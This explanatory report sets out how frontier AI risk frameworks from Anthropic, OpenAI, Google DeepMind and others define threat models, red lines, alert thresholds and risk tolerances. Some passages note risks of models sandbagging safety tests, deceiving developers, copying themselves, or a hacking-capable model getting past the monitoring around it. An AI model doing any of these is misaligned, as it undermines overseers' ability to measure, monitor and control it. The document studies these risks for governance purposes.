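# Frontier AI risk management frameworks: how red lines and early warning indicators are set

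## What a frontier AI risk framework is

A frontier AI risk management framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will look for severe risks in its most capable models, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model approaches that limit. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models at any given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The frameworks cover the largest risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that take over so much of AI research that people can no longer keep up with the results. Most everyday harms, such as biased answers, fall under other company policies.

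The best known examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Other companies have published similar documents. They did so voluntarily at first, but California law now requires large developers to have one.

### Deciding before the harm arrives

Most safety rules are written after accidents. Engineers, for example, learned a good deal about bridges from ones that collapsed. There is no comparable record of epidemics started with a chatbot's help, and waiting for one would be too late. But once a developer has trained a model, it can test what the model can do, so it can look for dangerous abilities before they cause any harm. Rules also need to be set well before launch, because a company that first asks whether a model is too dangerous in launch week is under pressure to release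 it, with the product finished and a competitor about to ship.

The frameworks deal with both problems through what people in the field call if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the developer promises to put Y in place before going any further. X is an ability that testers can check for today, used as a proxy for a harm that nobody has observed. Y is a set of protections, or a halt if the protections aren't enough.

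OpenAI ties the safeguards it requires to a model's level of capability. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This second rule came into play on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, and that nobody has to direct it from one step to the next. OpenAI based its judgement on evaluations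 and other evidence of Astra's capabilities, and that judgement alone was enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

A promise of this kind can fail on the "if" side, when tests miss an ability the model has, or on the "then" side, when keeping the promise is a greater burden than the company will accept. Anthropic has been unusually open about that burden. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional commitment.

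Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore now keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and another of more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the second list on its own. It still makes a narrower promise to delay development and deployment if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

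The argument is serious, and Anthropic isn't alone in making it. Google DeepMind writes that some of its mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared standards under which any developer must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it moves past each capability threshold. But Anthropic's change makes its commitments less predictable. An if-then commitment is meant to let outsiders know beforehand what a company will do at the line, and they mostly can't know this once the "if" includes the company's own reading of its competitors. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead, has not yet arisen.

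### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a living document. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. According to the summary of Google DeepMind (2024) in a public archive of AI policy documents, that version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

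That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such protocols. Four more had joined by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published policies. These came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore had no policy on METR's list.

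METR then looked for nine common elements across the twelve documents:

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
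| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Every company in METR's comparison promises safeguards, but fewer name the point at which those safeguards become necessary, and fewer still commit to testing thoroughly enough to find out whether a model has reached that point. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, which describe safeguards but say little about when they would be needed. The table records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence about oversight counts the same as a detailed procedure. It reflects the frameworks as of December 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that METR compared.

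The twelve policies most often cover threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some also cover persuasion, models that copy themselves and run on their own, or models that deceive their developers, but there is much less agreement about these.

### The five steps

Under the different names, the frameworks follow roughly the same procedure.

1. **Identify risks.** The developer works out which severe harms its models could contribute to, and ends up with a short list of written scenarios.
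2. **Set thresholds.** For each scenario the developer fixes the point at which the risk becomes intolerable, often with a lower mark that gives warning.
3. **Evaluate.** Testers measure what the model can do and produce a judgement of how near it is to each line.
4. **Mitigate.** Engineers add protections against misuse, theft and misbehaviour, and the result is an estimate of the risk that remains.
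5. **Govern.** Named people decide whether to go ahead and others check their work, which leaves a decision on record that somebody has to answer for.

Companies divide their frameworks differently. Google DeepMind's also has five parts, but they are risk identification, assessment of the risk before any protections, mitigation, assessment of the remaining risk, and a decision on whether to accept it. The framework covers governance in a separate chapter.

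Developers repeat these steps. Google DeepMind applies its process to successive saved versions of a model, before and after release. It makes a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable than those already covered.

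### The basic terms

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a person with an ordinary science degree wants to make a known biological weapon and asks a model for help.

A *threat model* describes how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm: who the person is, which steps lead to the harm, and at which steps the model makes a difference. Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on threat models. It traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to help someone follow them.

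*Risk tolerance* is the most risk the developer, or society, will accept. Ideally it is a number, the probability of a harm of a given size, but companies tend to use words. Anthropic's 2025 policy used "acceptable levels" and OpenAI uses "sufficiently minimize", and reasonable people could interpret either phrase very differently.

A *red line* is a point, chosen in advance, beyond which the risk is intolerable, so development or deployment stops unless the developer brings the risk down. Since nobody can measure the risk directly, companies usually define the line by what a model can do and call it a *capability threshold*. For the case above, Anthropic sets the threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Crossing a capability threshold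 usually doesn't stop development or deployment, because the threshold marks the level that would be intolerable *without added safeguards*. Anthropic's plan at this threshold is to keep a set of protections in force. If the protections fall short, a halt follows, at least where the company has promised one.

An *early warning indicator* is something measurable that changes before the model reaches the red line, such as a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The *alert threshold* is the value of that indicator at which closer testing or stronger safeguards begin. It is set below the red line because models keep improving between tests. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. It may also move the threshold when a model has reached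 it but still seems far from the critical level. Such a change is sensible if the threshold was too cautious, but making it habitually would be worrying.

Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in scaling. A year later, the company reviewed its compliance and found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It also found, as Anthropic (2026) records in its version history, that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had instead relied on observation and rough estimates.

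A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from an ability. Some safeguards control how people use the model, through training it to refuse, automatic filters on questions and answers, checks on who gets access, and monitoring for abuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the filters. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, while *marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already create. Google DeepMind considers both when it decides whether to accept the risk of misuse. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if rival public models are equally capable and have few protections. A model released under those conditions could therefore pass with a fairly large residual risk.

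### Translating the vocabularies

Two frameworks from outside the big American and British laboratories use terms that come up often in this field. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, uses red lines and yellow lines to divide models into green, yellow and red zones. The framework from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, borrows from the risk management of older industries. It pairs key risk indicators, which measure the danger, with key control indicators, which measure the protections. Each pair forms an if-then commitment, because a given reading on the risk indicator requires a given reading on the control indicator.

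| Framework | The main line | Lower or earlier mark | What the line calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability or usage threshold | No separate term in its table of thresholds | The company's planned mitigations; for the industry, a strong argument for safety |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical capability threshold | High capability threshold | High: safeguards before release, security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
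| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical capability level | Alert threshold; tracked capability level | Mitigations, security for the weights and an assessment of residual risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Red line | Yellow line | A stop unless the risk comes down |
| SaferAI | Threshold on a key risk indicator | None listed here | A matching threshold on a key control indicator |

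The rows don't match exactly. OpenAI's High threshold works as a red line for deployment because it blocks release until safeguards are in place, even though it sits below Critical, as a yellow line would. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, while Critical covers those that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind's tracked capability level, new in April 2026, marks a lower level of ability where the risk is "significant" but not yet "severe". It has its own, lighter requirements, so the alert threshold is the only one of these that serves purely as a warning.

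Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) cause the most confusion, partly because people use the term for both models and protections. In the 2025 policy, the ASL Standards were sets of technical and operational measures, and Anthropic needed the next set when a model crossed a capability threshold. The current policy keeps the name for Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections but no longer bases its recommendations on the levels. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will make the model safe. It instead asks developers for a strong argument and lets them decide how to make it.

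Other companies have moved in a similar direction. Google DeepMind wants its residual risk assessment of a model at a critical level to be informed by a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes having a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run continues as an aspiration. A safety case can be written for a model that nobody foresaw, while a checklist written two years earlier probably wouldn't fit it. Someone still has to judge whether the argument is sound. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually do the judging.

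As of December 2026, Anthropic's latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and is the fourth revision since the February rewrite. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025, and in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI has since published guidelines on safety cases and, in November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to deployment. No replacement for version 2 seems to have appeared, so High and Critical still have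 their April 2025 definitions.

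## Identifying the risks and describing how harm would happen

A developer can only set a threshold for a risk that somebody has thought of, so staff first list candidate risks, decide which belong in the framework, and write a threat model for each. They then look for the point in each threat model where AI changes the outcome.

That point determines what the testers measure later. If an attacker would mostly need help fixing failed laboratory work, the testers should test how well the model troubleshoots it. They would learn much less from a general biology exam.

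Older industries call the record of this work a risk register. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) recommends that it include the assumptions behind each risk, the methods used to find it and any later changes. An outsider can then tell whether a company considered a risk and rejected it or never thought of it.

### Where the list comes from

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on three sources to identify risks: existing literature, open-ended red teaming and risk modelling. Developers begin with the literature, including public catalogues of AI risks, which takes little effort and helps them avoid overlooking well-known risks. They may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must document the reason.

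But the literature contains only risks that people have already noticed. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research warning that a catalogue can look more complete than it is. They find a similar problem with databases of AI incidents, which often depend on voluntary reports. These databases may contain the events that attracted the most publicity rather than the most likely or most severe ones, and they don't include accidents that have never happened.

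Red teaming means trying to make a system do something harmful. Testers often work through fixed categories, but in open-ended red teaming they can follow anything that looks worrying. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long texts. A threat model for biological weapons might consider only what a model learned in training, yet a model that can also read a large stack of papers from a user may be able to help with things it didn't learn in training. Open-ended testers could discover this ability even if nobody had written about it, though they still wouldn't know whether it could lead to a catastrophe.

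Risk modelling describes how a risk would lead to harm. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which start with something going wrong and follow the possible consequences, and fault trees, which start with a failure and work back to its possible causes. An AI developer can likewise break a scenario into steps and estimate how likely each one is, which later helps in setting a numerical limit. This can reveal that a whole attack depends on one unremarkable step, which neither a catalogue of risks nor a surprising test result would show. Analysts can only model risks that somebody has already identified, so they still need catalogues and testing.

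Much of this work can happen before the final training run. Open-ended red teaming needs the model itself, so it falls in the busy period before release.

SaferAI has also assessed the twelve published company frameworks against its own method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports a median score of 16% for risk identification, with OpenAI highest at 32%. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

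The organisation that gave these scores also wrote the scoring criteria and helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. The scores cover only what the frameworks promise, so low scores are better evidence that commitments are missing than that the work isn't being done. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the assessment gives no credit for work described outside the frameworks.

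### Environment, threat source and capability

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI write their scenarios using a method called E-T-C analysis. The letters stand for deployment environment (where the model is running and what it can reach), threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do).

Suppose a criminal gang wants to use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The environment is a set of rented servers that hide the gang's identity, where the model has internet access and software tools. The threat source is the gang, which knows how to collect a ransom but has few skilled hackers. The capability is the model's ability to break into a protected network. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides capability into specialised security knowledge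 and general skills such as reasoning, coding and using tools. The gang's model would need both.

Suppose a criminal gang is able to demand money from victims but has no one who can break into their computer systems. The model could supply that missing skill, so testers should compare how far such a gang would get with the model and with the tools it already has.

Changing one of the three elements can greatly alter the result. If the gang can reach the model only through the developer's service, the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. If the attacker is a government agency with many hackers, the model may add little to a single break-in but allow the agency to run many operations at once.

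The threat source doesn't have to be a person with bad intentions. The Shanghai project's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four domains by their source:

- In misuse, outsiders exploit the model.
- In loss of control, the source is the model's own tendency to undermine human control.
- In accidents, an operator makes a mistake or the model misjudges a situation, for example in a power grid.
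- In systemic risks, the technology spreads faster than institutions can adapt to it.

Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks focus on what models can do, the last of the three elements in E-T-C analysis, and pay less systematic attention to where and how people will use them. E-T-C analysis is useful because writing down the environment makes that gap harder to overlook, but the environment is difficult to reproduce in a test. Shanghai AI Lab's cyber analysis describes criminal networks and secret state operations. In one of the lab's main tests, however, the environment is a sandbox, a contained workspace for running software, with security tools and an internet connection, and the threat source is a moderately knowledgeable attacker. None of the lab's seven test areas covers accidents.

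### Which risks get in

A developer can't write a detailed threat model for everything on a long list, so it needs a test for admission. OpenAI uses five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- *Plausible*: there is a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
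- *Net new*: the same outcome wasn't possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly stop it once it has begun.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular tests. One that does not meet all of them but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category, for which OpenAI works on better threat models and measurements.

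The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar test with four parts. According to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a frontier framework is most useful for a risk that goes beyond what existing tools allow, is severe and large in scale, has a credible (even if unlikely) path to extreme harm, and could take effect instantly or be irreversible.

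The Forum doesn't require a risk to be measurable. It also sets the threshold for large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI sets it at hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and injured nobody would meet the Forum's threshold but not OpenAI's.

The Forum's taxonomy has three domains on which the Forum sees a consensus emerging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third includes AI systems that act against human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. The table compares this taxonomy with four frameworks. "No" means that a framework has no separate category for the domain, though the developer may deal with it elsewhere.

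| Domain | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, as SaferAI assessed it in 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab's test areas | Frontier Model Forum's consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
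| Models acting against human intentions | No | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the twelve companies in SaferAI's comparison, only Google DeepMind covered all four of weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and manipulation. Shanghai AI Lab also tests whether models can copy themselves and whether several models will work together to commit fraud. The comparison uses Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's current weapons threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons.

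A developer may have more than one framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how it handles "systemic risks" under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but anyone checking whether the company covers a risk now has to read both.

### Risks that drop out

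Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies cover between two and four domains, and that most don't explain why they chose those. Companies with similar lists may have copied from one another or consulted the same experts. Sharing a good threat model is sensible, but it becomes a problem when a company adopts a scenario without checking its assumptions about deployment. A scenario written for a model on the developer's own servers may rely on monitoring and account bans, which offer no protection once anyone can download the model's weights.

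Developers may also leave out risks because they are hard to measure. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks and risks from models that act autonomously or replicate themselves. It argues that studies of these risks use immature methods and often lack clear threat models. Most companies don't give a reason for their exclusions, as Cohere does. But poor evidence about a risk doesn't show that the risk is small, and under SaferAI's rule developers would have to keep such a risk on the list.

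OpenAI's Research Categories are a better answer to the same problem. They include self-replication and *sandbagging*, where a model performs differently in safety tests than under real conditions. OpenAI promises to develop the threat models and improve the measurements. However, these categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so progress in these areas can't by itself trigger a halt under the rules tied to those thresholds.

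Slow harms are especially likely to be left out, because both OpenAI and the Forum favour risks that are sudden or irreversible. The Shanghai framework does include *passive loss of control*, in which people gradually give up oversight of AI systems. For example, a government office might hand over a few more decisions each year until none of its staff can check them, and there may be no identifiable day when the harm began. Persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in 2023 but no longer does, can also work gradually. Developers often assess a model early, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms emerge only after other companies have built the model into their products.

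Other risks arise before anyone outside the company can use the model, so a threat model that begins with a malicious customer will miss them. OpenAI describes one in its cybersecurity category, where a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get past the barriers and monitoring around it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. Automated AI research poses a similar danger because the acceleration of AI development would happen inside the company.

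This became a practical concern on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its still-unreleased model Astra. In E-T-C terms, the environment to analyse was then OpenAI's own computer network, and the possible threat sources included the model itself.

### How long the list should be

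The Frontier Model Forum makes a reasonable case for keeping to a short list of extreme risks. Other company policies already cover ordinary risks, and good threat modelling takes a lot of work, including expert surveys, workshops and crisis role-plays. Countries also broadly agree that extreme risks are dangerous, while their views on other AI harms may depend more on culture. A rule that can stop a company from developing a model is easier to defend, and probably easier to keep, when it applies only to a few catastrophes.

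A risk that a framework omits gets no threshold, and possibly no tests that would show the omission was a mistake. Requiring risks to be measurable can make this worse. Companies have most reason to pay for research on the domains they already track, so those become easier to measure while the others stay hard to measure. Developers also choose which risks to include. In SaferAI's assessment, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for inclusion but don't explain how the excluded risks fail to meet them.

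The arguments for a short list support limiting the number of thresholds much more strongly than they support limiting the initial search for risks. A developer could search widely, keep every serious candidate in a public register, and set thresholds for only a few. OpenAI's two sets of categories already partly do this. A paragraph on each rejected risk would often be enough to explain the decision and what evidence would change it.

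## Setting the red line

Once a developer has a threat model, it has to decide where on the path to harm it will stop, and describe that point so that others can check it. For the risk that the gang from the last section shuts down a hospital's computers, a developer could draw the line in four different ways. The examples below use invented wording.

| Kind of line | Example | What the developer has to find out |
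|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | The model must not contribute substantially to an attack that shuts down a hospital | Whether the model would help with any plausible version of the attack |
| Capability | The model must not be able to break into a typical hospital network on its own | What the model can do in a test |
| Estimated risk | The chance of such an attack must stay below 1 in 1,000 a year | How many gangs try and how often they succeed |
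| Marginal risk | The model must not add more than 1 in 1,000 a year to that chance | The same, and what the chance would be without the model |

### Forbidden outcomes

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first name the catastrophes the company must try to prevent. They then write threat scenarios that could lead to each one, and list the abilities or tendencies a model would need for each scenario. Finally, testers judge whether the model, without safeguards, could "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

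Meta's list of outcomes includes large-scale loss through fraud and scams. In the matching scenario, AI picks the victims, wins their trust and moves the money, at a much lower cost than is possible without frontier AI. This would require, among other abilities, running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with very little human help.

Meta's main argument for starting from outcomes is that catastrophes change less than models do. A list of dangerous abilities needs rewriting as the technology advances, while a mass poisoning would be just as bad in ten years. This approach also gives every test a purpose, because testers know which harm each ability could lead to.

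Nobody can test a model for an outcome directly, so the red line depends on a judgement about how much the model contributes. Meta rates a model High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. It rates a model Critical if continued development could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Meta's table of thresholds doesn't quantify "substantially". "Uniquely" is even more open to interpretation, since a company could argue that a rival's model would have enabled the same attack. At the Critical level, Meta promises to protect the model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, the table has no such qualification at the High level, where the danger is smaller.

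For loss of control, Meta looks for the failure of two controls that people have today: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It doesn't try to list the possible catastrophes, because it thinks many of them are impossible to foresee. This approach seems sensible, because many routes to disaster would involve one of those failures, and testers have some hope of anticipating these failures.

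### Capabilities

Most company frameworks base their red lines on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this approach is attractive because capability tests give much less uncertain results than risk estimates. The paper still considers capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared.

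Some researchers find that developers have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and have paid less attention to how likely that harm is. This can make a line too strict, for example when the people who would misuse the model can't access it. It can also make lines inconsistent. A company might accept far more risk from persuasion than from autonomy without having decided to, because it never converted the two thresholds into a common unit.

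The easiest way to keep a model under a capability threshold is to test it poorly, since a model looks less capable than it is when testers don't push it hard. Vague wording also helps, because a company can debate for a long time whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. Developers can make the wording more exact. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. But even a precise measure of capability doesn't show how much harm would follow.

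### Estimated risk

A risk line limits the harm itself, as a combination of its probability and severity. Koessler and colleagues point out that every release already involves choosing how much risk to accept. A company that deploys a model might, for example, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, whether or not it has written the figure down.

A company that writes down a limit on harm in deaths or dollars can compare very different dangers and put its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the estimate is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers are free to find better or cheaper ones.

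A company bound by this kind of red line has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate of risk, and the uncertainty is large enough to make one look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among separate assessors so that no single assessor controls the total. For a biological attack, different assessors could estimate the model's effect on conceiving the attack and on acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent.

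The effect of a risk limit also depends on which hazards and what period it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. An AI developer that applied the full limit to each of three scenarios would triple the total risk it allowed, and could raise it further by dividing the scenarios more finely. Counting only harm within 12 months can also allow more risk, because it may leave out harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

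### Marginal risk

A marginal red line limits only the risk that a model adds to existing risk. This kind of limit is fairer where AI worsens an old problem. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers before language models existed, and a developer can't reasonably be held responsible for all such attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer marginal limits for these risks, but want them set in absolute terms rather than as percentages. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more people dying than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

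"Without it" is hard to define. The comparison could be with internet searches, the company's own earlier models, models that rivals already offer, or models that rivals will probably offer soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that the last choice could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, calls using existing models as a baseline a "slippery slope". If each new release is allowed to add 1 in 10,000 to the risk from the previous one, ten releases could add 1 in 1,000 even though each of them passed. The Berkeley researchers worry most about models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't take the weights back if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

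A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI uses the tools of about 2021 as its baseline. When Meta decides whether to include an outcome, its baseline is what people could do without general-purpose AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic allows itself to argue from marginal risk when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what benefits justify going ahead. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic also requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is relatively small. These rules make the argument visible but don't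 limit the absolute risk.

### What other industries accept

Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical tolerances for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected several of them:

| Activity | Harm | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
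| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Campos and colleagues convert the aviation figure into one catastrophic failure for every 114,155 years of flying. The rate is per hour of flight, and many aircraft are in the air at once, so the expected wait for a crash is shorter than that.

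Many industries use two limits, as in the British examples. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means making improvements until the cost of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this standard vague and say it can discourage innovation, but it gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk once they are below the upper limit.

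Regulators have no agreed figure that AI developers could borrow. The Swiss and British risk limits for events that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have copied their tolerances from other industries or countries, and some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators tried to, using aviation to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model helped make it.

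The harm from AI also has no obvious geographic boundary. The American nuclear rules cover people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach people anywhere.

### Turning a tolerance into a threshold

Somebody has to translate a tolerance such as "1 in 10,000 a year" into things testers can measure, because benchmarks don't measure that probability directly. Campos and colleagues do this by pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. If the risk indicator passes a value *x*, the control indicator must reach a value *y* for the residual risk to stay within the tolerance. Any two of *x*, *y* and the tolerance determine the third.

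Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer must reach a particular level of security for a model's weights if the model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Tying the security requirement to that score is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Where the damage can't be quantified, they would accept a description of an event with a numerical limit on its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

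The translation depends on the probabilities that analysts assign to each step of the threat model, based on test results and structured surveys of experts. For example, they could ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malicious software into a large American company. Those tasks can then serve as the risk indicator, because scores on them are tied to the likelihood of a real attack.

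The control indicator works the same way for safeguards. It might measure how difficult the weights are to steal, or how many conversations a month get past the model's restrictions. This gives engineers a target before they choose specific protections. If they can't reach it, Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development. They also treat the risk tolerance as a budget, so a company that wants to build a better coding model could allocate more of its allowed risk to cyberattacks and would have less left for other risks.

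### Why the baseline decides the result

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a certain catastrophe. Twenty groups a year try to cause it, and without AI each has a 1 in a million chance of success. At such low probabilities, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds:

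20 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 in 100,000

The tolerance is five times this baseline, so a model may raise each group's chance of success at most fivefold. If the model also encourages more people to try, doubling the number of attempts to 40, the limit falls to 2.5-fold. If the true baseline is ten times what the developer thought, the risk without AI is 2 in 10,000, which already exceeds the tolerance.

The same calculation can include safeguards. Suppose the model without safeguards would multiply the chance of success by 20, and the safeguards block all help to a share *s* of attempts. The average multiplier is then 20(1 − *s*) + *s*, which must not exceed the limit.

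| Invented case | Most the model may raise success | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5-fold | 79% |
| The model also doubles the attempts | 2.5-fold | 92% |
| The baseline is ten times higher | No increase allowed | Even 100% isn't enough |

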